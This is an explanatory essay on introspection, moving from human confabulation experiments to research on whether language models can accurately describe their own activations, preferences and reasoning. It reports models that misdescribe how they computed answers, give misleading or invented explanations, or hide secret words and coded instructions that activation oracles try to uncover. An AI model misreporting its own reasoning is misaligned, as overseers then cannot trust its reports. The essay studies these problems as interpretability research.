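The philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined an instrument he called an autocerebroscope. It would show a person her own brain activity as it happened, so that she could compare it with what she was feeling.

One difficulty is that looking at the screen changes what it shows. Suppose that the screen displays the activity *a* of a brain region that responds to brightness, and that it gets brighter as *a* rises. Without the screen, *a* would be 10 units, and each unit on display adds another half unit:

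*a* = 10 + 0.5*a*, so *a* = 20.

The screen settles on 20, which accurately measures the person's present state, but she would not be in that state if she weren't looking. If she knows how strongly the screen affects her, she can work back to 10, as a physicist can correct for the heat her thermometer absorbs. If each unit on the screen added a whole unit or more to *a*, *a* would climb until something else stopped it, as sound does when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker.

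An autocerebroscope based on fMRI would also lag by several seconds, because blood flow takes that long to respond to nerve activity. Breuer's theorem implies that no part of the person using it could register the whole of her present state, whatever the screen displayed. Neither limit would prevent her from following one region or one mood.

Suppose a scientist watches her own brain activity on a screen, and a certain pattern seems to appear whenever she feels anxious. She then has both introspective and perceptual evidence about the same moment, a combination Battaglia and colleagues thought impossible. A colleague could test whether the match is real by secretly replacing the live picture with a recording from the previous week. If she kept reporting a match just as often, she would be imagining it.

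But she could not learn what the patterns mean from Feigl's instrument alone. She could label one "anxiety" only because she had reported feeling anxious. Research that uses ordinary brain scans to study experience also depends on such reports, so their reliability matters.

### Explanations for choices nobody made

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what causes their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. The shoppers did not mention position when they gave their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the experimenters asked directly.

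In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people failed to notice most of the swaps and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

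Such a sincere but invented explanation is called a confabulation. Some striking examples come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When he then pointed to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not received the image of the snow, but he gave this explanation instead of saying that he didn't know why he had picked the shovel.

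These experiments show that people can explain their behaviour fluently without knowing its cause or noticing that they don't know it, but not how often this happens. In each case, people had little chance of detecting the real cause, which was an influence they would never have suspected, a conjuring trick, or a picture that never reached the half of the brain that controls speech. Choice blindness experiments also test people's memory for faces, not just their knowledge of their reasons. To find out how accurate ordinary explanations are, researchers would need to know the real reasons behind ordinary choices.

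### The weights behind a choice

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to infer those reasons from the choices themselves. Each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films, with nine attributes listed for each. The experimenters told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

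One way to choose is to give each attribute a weight, multiply, and add up the results. Suppose that size has a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9:

A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.695

B: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555

A person who chooses this way prefers A. Someone who takes a shortcut by counting both attributes equally gets 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, and so prefers B. Other shortcuts are to decide by a single attribute, or to consider which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. These methods lead to different choices often enough that a computer can estimate from 100 choices which method and weights a person used. Only 40% of participants did the full calculation. Morris and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed everybody did, and so may have judged people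 ignorant of their own reasons when the researchers' model of those reasons was wrong.

Participants then reported the weights and methods they thought they had used. For each person, the team calculated the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
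|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the method about 17% of the time, so participants knew a good deal about their weights and less about their methods. The result for weights surprised specialists. When the team described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation, their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. They predicted the figure for methods almost exactly.

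Participants might still have worked out their weights as a stranger would, by remembering what they chose and drawing conclusions. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred the weights. These observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts them at about 0.63 and 0.32. The participants did better without being paid for accuracy. They seem to have had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider could not get from what they saw and did. (Plunkett and colleagues have since made a similar comparison with language models.)

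The advantage may not come from introspection. Someone who has always hated small flats can report that size mattered to her without having observed herself choosing. If such self-knowledge explained the difference, people with more experience of renting homes or watching films should have been more accurate, and observers should have done better with participants of a similar background. Neither was true. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle the matter. They suggest subtly altering how people choose, in a way no one would predict, and testing whether those people can report the change. The experimenters would then know the cause, as Nisbett and Wilson did, and could also measure how much it mattered.

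The conditions were more favourable to introspection than those of most choices outside a laboratory. Participants had been told to watch how they chose, and the printed table of attributes gave them a list of possible reasons. Morris and colleagues add that people may be less accurate, or less candid, about choices that reveal prejudice.

Still, the two bodies of evidence are largely consistent. People can often report which of several visible considerations mattered most to them, at least soon after a series of similar choices. They are much less reliable about influences they had no reason to suspect, and a fluent explanation is little evidence that they have found the cause. Accuracy in the 2025 study ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate.

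A friend who has just picked a flat from a list can probably tell you whether she cared more about the size or the kitchen. To find out whether the flat's place at the end of the list made her more likely to pick it, it would be better to show other people the same flats in a different order.

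## Training a language model to describe its own network

Morris and colleagues had to estimate the weights behind people's choices from the choices themselves. With a language model, researchers can experiment on the network directly and record the results. Li and colleagues trained models on such records to find out whether a model can learn to describe a network, and whether it describes its own better than another model's.

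They trained explainers to answer three questions about a target:

- What kind of text activates a given direction?
- If someone replaces one of the target's activations, does its answer change, and to what?
- If someone removes a hint from a quiz question, does the target's answer change, and to what?

### A direction in place of a word

The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few directions from a large set. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the set contained about 131,000 directions, called features.

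Li and colleagues asked about a feature by writing a prompt such as "What does ___ mean at layer 9?" and putting the feature's 4,096 numbers in place of the missing word. The explainer then had to describe the feature from those numbers alone, without any of the passages that activate it.

The reference descriptions came from the public catalogue Neuronpedia. A language model had written its entries from passages on which each feature was active. This kind of automatic labelling grew out of earlier work on single units, including *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023).

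Training made the reference description more probable, one token at a time. Suppose the reference is "city names", and the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

−ln(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92.

The loss would be zero if the explainer assigned both words a probability of 1. It measures agreement with the catalogue, whether or not the catalogue is right.

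Li and colleagues then tested the explainers on 1,550 features kept out of the training data. An automatic judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each description between 0 and 1 against the catalogue entry.

A second score tests the description without using the catalogue entry. Another language model, the simulator, is given the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity. For the passage "Tokyo and Paris are cities", suppose the real activity is 9, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the simulator, given the description "city names", predicts 10, 0, 10, 0, 0. The correlation is 0.98. Real features are much harder to predict, and the catalogue's own entries averaged only 0.43.

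The simulator also let Li and colleagues run a harder test. They had trained the explainers only on single features, but in this test they gave them full activations, the complete lists of numbers that the target computes on ordinary web text.

### Close relatives do as well as the model itself

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as the target, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations, simulator |
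|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's own model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE (no training) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Catalogue entries | 100 | 43.3 | – |

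The nearest-neighbour method copies the catalogue entry of the most similar training feature. All the trained explainers beat it on held-out features, so the explainers had learned more than a list of examples. A model nearly nine times the size of the target did worse than the target model itself, so general ability is not the main reason for the target's better result.

Li and colleagues tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. The judge's scores don't support the hypothesis if it is taken literally. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target, an earlier version with the same architecture and a very similar training history, yet their scores are statistically indistinguishable. The same is true of the instruction-tuned version, which its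 developers trained further to follow requests. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43, and Llama-3.1-8B, which is from a different model family, scored 34.

What the good explainers share is a way of representing things. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that "city" was the direction (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in another. The sum that measures how well the two patterns match is

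1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

Both networks represent cities equally well, but the first one's pattern would mean something else in the second. The pattern needs to be translated, which in this case only requires swapping the two numbers. Li and colleagues call this translation a projection. For Llama-3.1-70B, whose lists are 8,192 numbers long, the projection uses about 34 million multipliers per layer.

Li and colleagues measured how closely each explainer's activations matched the target's on the same text. By one measure, the match was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the instruction-tuned model, 21% for the 70B model after alignment and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. Explainers that matched more closely generally gave better explanations. The 70B model shows this most clearly because they trained it twice, once with a projection that started from random numbers and once with a projection already fitted to bring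 the target's activations as close as possible to the 70B model's own on the same text. The fitted projection raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, with no change in the model's size or knowledge.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model's advantage over other models in describing its own network is simply a consequence of architecture. The model already computes in its own space of representations, while a different model must first learn to translate those representations. In their view, the advantage doesn't show that a model has a special way of examining itself.

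The advantage may come from shared training history rather than "architecture". Qwen3-8B also uses lists of 4,096 numbers, yet its activations hardly matched the target's. A network's architecture doesn't determine which direction represents cities, because that depends on training. A useful addition would have been a model with Llama's architecture, trained from scratch from a different random start. If it did as badly as Qwen, shared training history would explain the advantage.

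But the objection seems right in substance for feature descriptions. Every explainer received the same list of numbers, so the target's own model had no information that the others lacked. Being the same kind of model as the target only helped it interpret those numbers better.

That can still be a practical advantage, since labelled features take a lot of resources to produce. With 1,024 examples per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached a judge score of roughly 54 (71% of its final score) and Qwen3-8B reached roughly 25 (35% of its final score). The nearest-neighbour method needed the whole training set to reach 58.5.

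### What training adds

Training changes the explainer, so it ends up describing a closely related model rather than itself. Singh and colleagues see a wider problem with experiments that train a model to report on itself. Training may create a new mechanism for that one task, and success would then be little evidence of what the model could do before.

Only one explainer in the table has exactly the target's weights. It uses SelfIE, a method from 2024 that puts the list of numbers into a prompt as if it were a word and asks the untrained model what the word means. The results depend heavily on how large the inserted numbers are, so Li and colleagues tried five sizes and reported the best result.

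Untrained Llama did badly on single features, with a judge score of 40.1. On full activations it scored 43.3, well above Qwen3-8B and the aligned 70B model, both of which had been trained. Choosing the best of five attempts raises Llama's score, but the gap to Qwen is more than 20 points. So the model could already interpret its own activations to some extent before training. This isn't very surprising, because each layer has to use what earlier layers have put into the same list of numbers. Training then improved the score by about six points on full activations, and by much more on features.

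### When the pupil corrects the textbook

Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of held-out features scored slightly higher on the simulator than the catalogue entries did, 45.1 against 43.3, even though the model had learned from entries of the same kind. A model can do better than its training data when the errors in that data are scattered. If the catalogue is right about most features that resemble one another and wrong about a few at random, the easiest rule to learn is the correct one.

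Alternatively, the explainer may have learned a style of description that suits the simulator without being more accurate. Li and colleagues did not train it on simulator scores, which makes this less likely. However, they had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia's labels, so the two scores are less independent than they appear.

A person reviewed 100 of the judge's zero scores and attributed about 44% to poor labels in the catalogue, about 27% to plain errors by the explainer, 18% to features that were active too rarely to provide much evidence, and 11% to mistakes by the judge. In a separate check on the judge, one person compared 100 pairs of descriptions and said which description in each pair was better. The person and the judge agreed completely on 64 pairs and took opposite sides on only three. Li and colleagues report 81% agreement, which includes partial credit for near misses.

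*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a newer method for the same task, checks its reference descriptions in more detail. A language model reads each description alongside passages on which the feature is active, and marks whether the description fits each passage. This could catch a description that fits only a few striking examples, though the checker is again a language model.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

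The other two questions have sounder reference answers, because they come from running the target again and not from a language model's opinion.

Li and colleagues used activation patching for the question about replaced activations, as in the Paris and Rome example. They gave the target a short list of permitted answers and replaced its activations at one token, across a block of layers. The explainer received the original text, the position, the layers and the replacement activation, and had to predict whether the target's answer would change and what it would be.

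The hint experiment used multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer was given the question and the hint, and had to predict the target's answer without the hint. The wording was chosen so that removing the hint would change the target's answer in roughly half the cases.

The table shows the percentage of predictions that were right in full.

| Task | Target | Same model, trained | Other model, trained | Same model, untrained |
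|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Replaced activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

"Other model" means Llama-3.1-8B when Qwen3-8B is the target, and the reverse. The target's own model scores higher in every row. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of the hint questions. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar mistake about their own choices. After training, Qwen3-8B could usually identify an influence on the target's answer, which is a real gain in faithfulness.

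It is less clear that the explainers learned this by examining the network. For the replacement task, Li and colleagues also trained explainers without giving them the replacement activation. Qwen3-8B's score in explaining itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama-3.1-8B scored in explaining Qwen with the activation. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 45.2 without the activation and Qwen scored 41.7 with it. More than half of a model's advantage in explaining itself therefore remains when it is given nothing from inside the network.

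A likely reason is that a trained copy still behaves much as the original does. In many cases the replacement leaves the answer unchanged, and the copy can get those right if it knows what it would have answered. The hint task involves no activations, and the copy can predict what the original would say without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. A different model has to learn from examples how the original answers.

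The explainers can read activations when a task requires it. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to identify the token and block of layers an activation came from, given the activation and the text. The model was right 98.7% of the time. The replacement task turned out to require this ability less than its design suggests.

### Asking an activation anything

Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, which they called activation oracles, to answer any question about a set of activations.

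An oracle starts as a copy of its target. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the target's activations at those positions near the start of the network. If *h* is the oracle's own list of numbers at a placeholder and *v* is the target's, the new list is

*h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|,

where |*h*| and |*v*| are the overall sizes of the two lists. This adds the target's pattern at the same strength as what is already there, so nobody has to try out different sizes, as SelfIE requires.

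The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about instructions the target had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and supplying the words that came before or after a given activation.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. In one test, a version of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another test, the target model followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle scored 59%, only slightly better than the 52% for earlier methods.

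Another experiment addresses the doubt about the replacement task. The researchers trained several models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a line such as "My name is Maria Silva". They asked an oracle that had never seen the biographies for details such as Maria's favourite food. The oracle's resemblance to the target couldn't have supplied these details, because the target had learned them separately. Oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for the openly available models, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some of the rise could come from better guessing, but the oracles seem to have read at least a few facts that existed only in the target's weights.

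Karvonen and colleagues did not compare an oracle with an equally trained model from another family. They cite Li and colleagues for the claim that a model explains itself better than another model can explain it. They also warn that oracles often guess wrongly and do not express doubt.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the oracles released for Qwen3 models and found that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When the testers pressed for details, the oracles produced confident but made-up ones. Many apparent successes could be explained more simply by text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the words near an activation and paraphrases them, without detecting anything the target had worked out but not written. The oracles' training encourages this. A forum post by the same critics, *current activation oracles are hard to use*,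 counts about 600,000 of the million training examples as exercises in identifying nearby words. The secret-word and biography tests are better evidence because the text did not contain the answer.

Invented details are also a problem for Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which are rewarded when a copy of the model can rebuild an activation from their description of it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions contain false claims about the text the target model was processing, and that further training does not make such claims rarer. The reward may explain why. The description "a letter from a worried father" could help rebuild the activation even if the writer was a worried mother, since most of the pattern would be the same.

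*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce such inventions. A model turns an activation back into text before anyone asks it a question, so the wording of the question can't suggest an answer.

### Teaching an outsider to read

If the home advantage is mostly a matter of translation, a better translator should shrink it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) provides a test. It gives the reading model an adapter, a small network that turns one activation from the target into a series of artificial words, whereas Li and colleagues' outsiders had only a simple projection. The adapter first trained on about 469,000 examples to help the reading model reconstruct the target's text. The adapter and the reading model then both trained on 950,000 questions and answers.

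The questions were about the content of short texts that the target had read, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage. The table shows how well different models answered them from the activations of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Both scores compare the answer with a reference, one by wording and the other by meaning, and higher is better.

| Reading model | Wording | Meaning |
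|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with adapter | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with adapter | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B, with adapter | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B, with adapter | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B, with adapter | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as an activation oracle | 0.273 | 0.362 |

A Qwen model half the size of Llama came close to Llama's own score, and a larger one slightly exceeded it. With Li and colleagues' simple projection, the larger outside model had done worse than the target model itself. The differences at the top of this table are small, and scores varied a great deal from question to question, so they don't justify concluding that the 14B model reads Llama's activations better than Llama does. But these results give little sign that a model's activations contain information only that model can read.

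The researchers also checked that the answers depended on the activations. When they removed the adapter's output but kept the rest of the training, the model still sorted texts into categories fairly well, presumably because it had learned which answers were common. It did much worse on particular facts.

These questions are easier in one respect than those of Li and colleagues, because a model can answer them through text inversion alone. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes its output as a reading of the information in an activation, not as an explanation of how the network uses that information. Adapters may therefore remove most of the advantage a model has in describing its own features, since a different model mainly needs the activations translated. They would help much less with the hint questions, where the target's own model did best and there was no activation to translate.

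## Whether a model's self-reports come from inspecting itself

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combined the two and answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

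The model got the sum right but misdescribed how it had done it, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study chose stockings for one reason and gave another. It had learned from many explanations of carrying, but to describe its own method correctly, it would have needed some internal route from the calculation to the report.

One false report doesn't prove there is no such route. Someone who can't say why she chose a pair of stockings may still know that she has a headache. Researchers have therefore looked for states that a model can report correctly, and have tried to rule out guessing.

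### Three standards for a self-report

People use "introspection" for several abilities, and much of the disagreement about models is over which of these abilities an experiment has shown. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls a report grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but its report isn't grounded if it is only repeating a phrase it learned in training.

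A grounded report may still give an outsider no new information. When a model classifies a film review as hostile, its answer depends on its activations, but anyone could reach the same answer by reading the review. Singh and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on something in the network that nobody could work out from the input alone.

They also require what they call second-order computation, or self-monitoring. The model must represent its own state, such as "I was guessing", and base its report on that representation. They contrast this with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might detect tampering very reliably, and it uses information that is not in the input, but it reacts to the network's state without representing it.

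Accuracy alone can't establish self-monitoring, because the simple rule could be just as accurate. Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test for it. They suggest looking for a feature that responds to many kinds of disturbance and that researchers can separate from cues such as size. Other parts of the network should also use the feature, for example to express doubt. They also note that some philosophers think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If so, a model without self-monitoring might be in the same position as people.

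### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They found that it predicted this behaviour better than a different model with equally good information about it. This suggests privileged access, but Singh and colleagues point out, as Binder's team had, that the model could succeed by simulation, without representing its own state. If it were asked whether its poem about Brighton would mention the sea, it could begin to work out the poem internally and check. Someone who imagines a sad film to find out whether she would cry does much the same.

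Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) argue that models predict one another better the more alike they are. They found no further advantage when a model predicts itself, so they doubt that being the same model matters in itself. Lindsey agrees that self-prediction doesn't demonstrate that a model is aware of its own processing. He still attributes the advantage to privileged access, because a model can use its own learned abstractions and an outsider can't. The dispute is partly about what "privileged" means. If a near-copy would predict the model equally well, the model has better access than most observers, but not unique access.

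Song's team also asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model assigns a probability to every sentence it reads, so if its judgements were based on those probabilities, they should match its own probabilities better than another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the judgements did not match the model's own probabilities any better.

A model's report of its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, can also look more impressive than it is. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. But the program normally applies the setting to the network's output, so the network has no direct access to it and has to infer it from the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model asked to write a "factual" sentence generally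 reports a low temperature. Anyone who saw the request could make the same guess. Song's team would count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation, and such a guess does not meet that standard.

### Reporting preferences that researchers had planted

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) removed the most obvious basis for guessing. They invented 100 people, each choosing among things with five numerical attributes, such as flats or refrigerators. They gave each person five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed these weights, without showing the models the weights.

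The team then used new choices to estimate the weights each model was actually using, and asked the model in a separate conversation how heavily it weighted each attribute. Singh and colleagues give the correlations and call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the model used and planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
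| Model's reports and weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, in new domains, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original model, before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows that common sense about what people want from a flat didn't help. The models also couldn't have inferred the answer from their own choices, because those were in a different conversation. Training on accurate reports also helped the models describe preferences that nobody had planted, raising the correlation for those from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

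These reports depend on information that an observer of the conversation doesn't have. But an outsider could estimate the same weights by asking the model to make enough choices, as Plunkett's team did, so the model's access is privileged only relative to observers who can't do this.

It is also uncertain whether the models examined anything when they gave their reports. The fine-tuning that changed their choices may have stored a fact about those choices too, which the models could then recall, just as a person may remember that she dislikes small flats without thinking about any flat. Plunkett's team acknowledge this possibility. Lindsey describes a similar case, in which Claude models judged whether they knew about a person. The mechanism that made this judgement seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person, so a system can apparently answer a question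 about its knowledge without retrieving that knowledge.

### Explanations that help someone else predict

Plunkett's team knew which factors drove the models' decisions because they had instilled them. Nobody knows this for ordinary decisions, but an explanation that names what drove a decision should help others predict what the model will decide in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of similar cases.

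In a typical pair, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If *a* is its accuracy without the explanation and *b* its accuracy with it, the score is

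(*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, for example, the score is 0.07/0.20, or 35%.

The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. But some explanations were seriously misleading. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

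A plausible explanation might help the predictor whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The last column shows the second score divided by the first.

| Model family | Own explanation | Other family's explanation | Share of the benefit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
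| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Every model family's own explanations did better than those from other families, by statistically significant margins. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Most of the benefit, though, came from information that another model could supply. Some of the rest may come from the private notes that many of these models write before answering, although the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage.

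The comparison also used only substitute explanations from other model families. Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, so an earlier GPT model might explain GPT-5's decisions as well as GPT-5 does. The study therefore supports a modest form of privileged access, but it doesn't show whether that access belongs to the individual model or to its family.

### Labels that the input gives away

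In other experiments, researchers ask a model about its activations directly. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's activations along some direction, then showed the model examples with their group labels. The model could then label new descriptions fairly well. The researchers took this as evidence that it was monitoring its activations.

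Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same labels, using only the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer processes them. Given the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model. So the words alone could be used to predict labels that came from deep inside the network.

They also shuffled the labels used to find a direction, which produced one unrelated to the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy on this direction dropped almost to what they would have scored by always naming the more common group. The test is demanding, since a person couldn't report an arbitrary combination of nerve cells either. The result shows that the original success wasn't evidence of privileged access, but it leaves open whether models have such access to more important states.

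A 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues has the same weakness. They told a model something false, such as that Rome is the capital of France, measured how strongly its activations favoured each answer, and asked it to predict which of three strength levels applied. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues' classifier, which saw only the words "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. The task can therefore be done this well without inspecting the model's activations. The similar scores don't show that the model used the same clues as the classifier, because the classifier learned from several hundred examples and the model from 30.

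### Planting a concept

A researcher can avoid this problem by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. Lindsey did this in the experiment where a model detected the pattern for capital letters. For a more systematic test, he chose 50 words at random. For example, he recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", subtracted its average activations for other words, and treated the difference as the pattern for bread.

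He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept. If it mentioned bread first, it might have inferred the injection from its own writing.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have no false alarms in 100 trials only about one time in 20, so false alarms are probably rare.

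Naming the concept is not very surprising, because adding the pattern for bread to a network makes the word "bread" more likely. Saying yes is harder to explain, because bread has no obvious connection with tampering. An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey tried the same patterns with unrelated questions whose answer was no. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to these more often.

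The ability was fragile. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed one. In another trial he injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean was calm. Successful replies often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that the model may have made these details up.

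These reports are grounded, because he created the state, the reports changed with it, and the text gave no clue. On about one trial in five, then, the model had what amounts to privileged access to a planted state. He argues that a model must in some sense have registered that its state was odd before it could answer yes, though he doesn't claim to have shown self-monitoring directly.

### Telling an injection from a suggestion

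The model may detect only that something is odd, not that the oddity is in its own network. Singh and colleagues tested this with trials in which they made no injection and instead began the prompt with sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi". They call this the gaslight condition.

When Gemma-3-27B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", it reported an injection in 10.9% of the trials that had one and in 48.5% of the gaslight trials. Some of the reports in the gaslight trials may be reasonable, because a model that reads such a prompt and has only these two options could think "injection" is closer to the truth. So Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows the percentage of trials in which Llama-3.1-70B gave each answer, with one wording of the question.

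| What the researchers did | Said "nothing" | Said "injection" | Said "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Averaged over the three kinds of trial, the model was right about 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It was more than twice as likely to report an injection after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so that answer is some evidence of an injection. But it also reported a manipulated prompt more often when the researchers had injected a concept and left the prompt alone than when they had manipulated the prompt. With another wording, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

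Their choice of layer may have made the task harder. They used the settings at which each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama-3.1-70B in the main version of the test meant injecting at layer 2 of 80. The remaining layers then process the injected pattern together with the words, so the model may have little to distinguish it from text. Lindsey injected his concepts about two thirds of the way through the model. In a separate experiment of his, Opus 4.1 could often name an injected concept and also copy word for word the sentence it was reading. It can evidently distinguish injected concepts from text to some extent, but nobody outside Anthropic can run the gaslight test on its activations.

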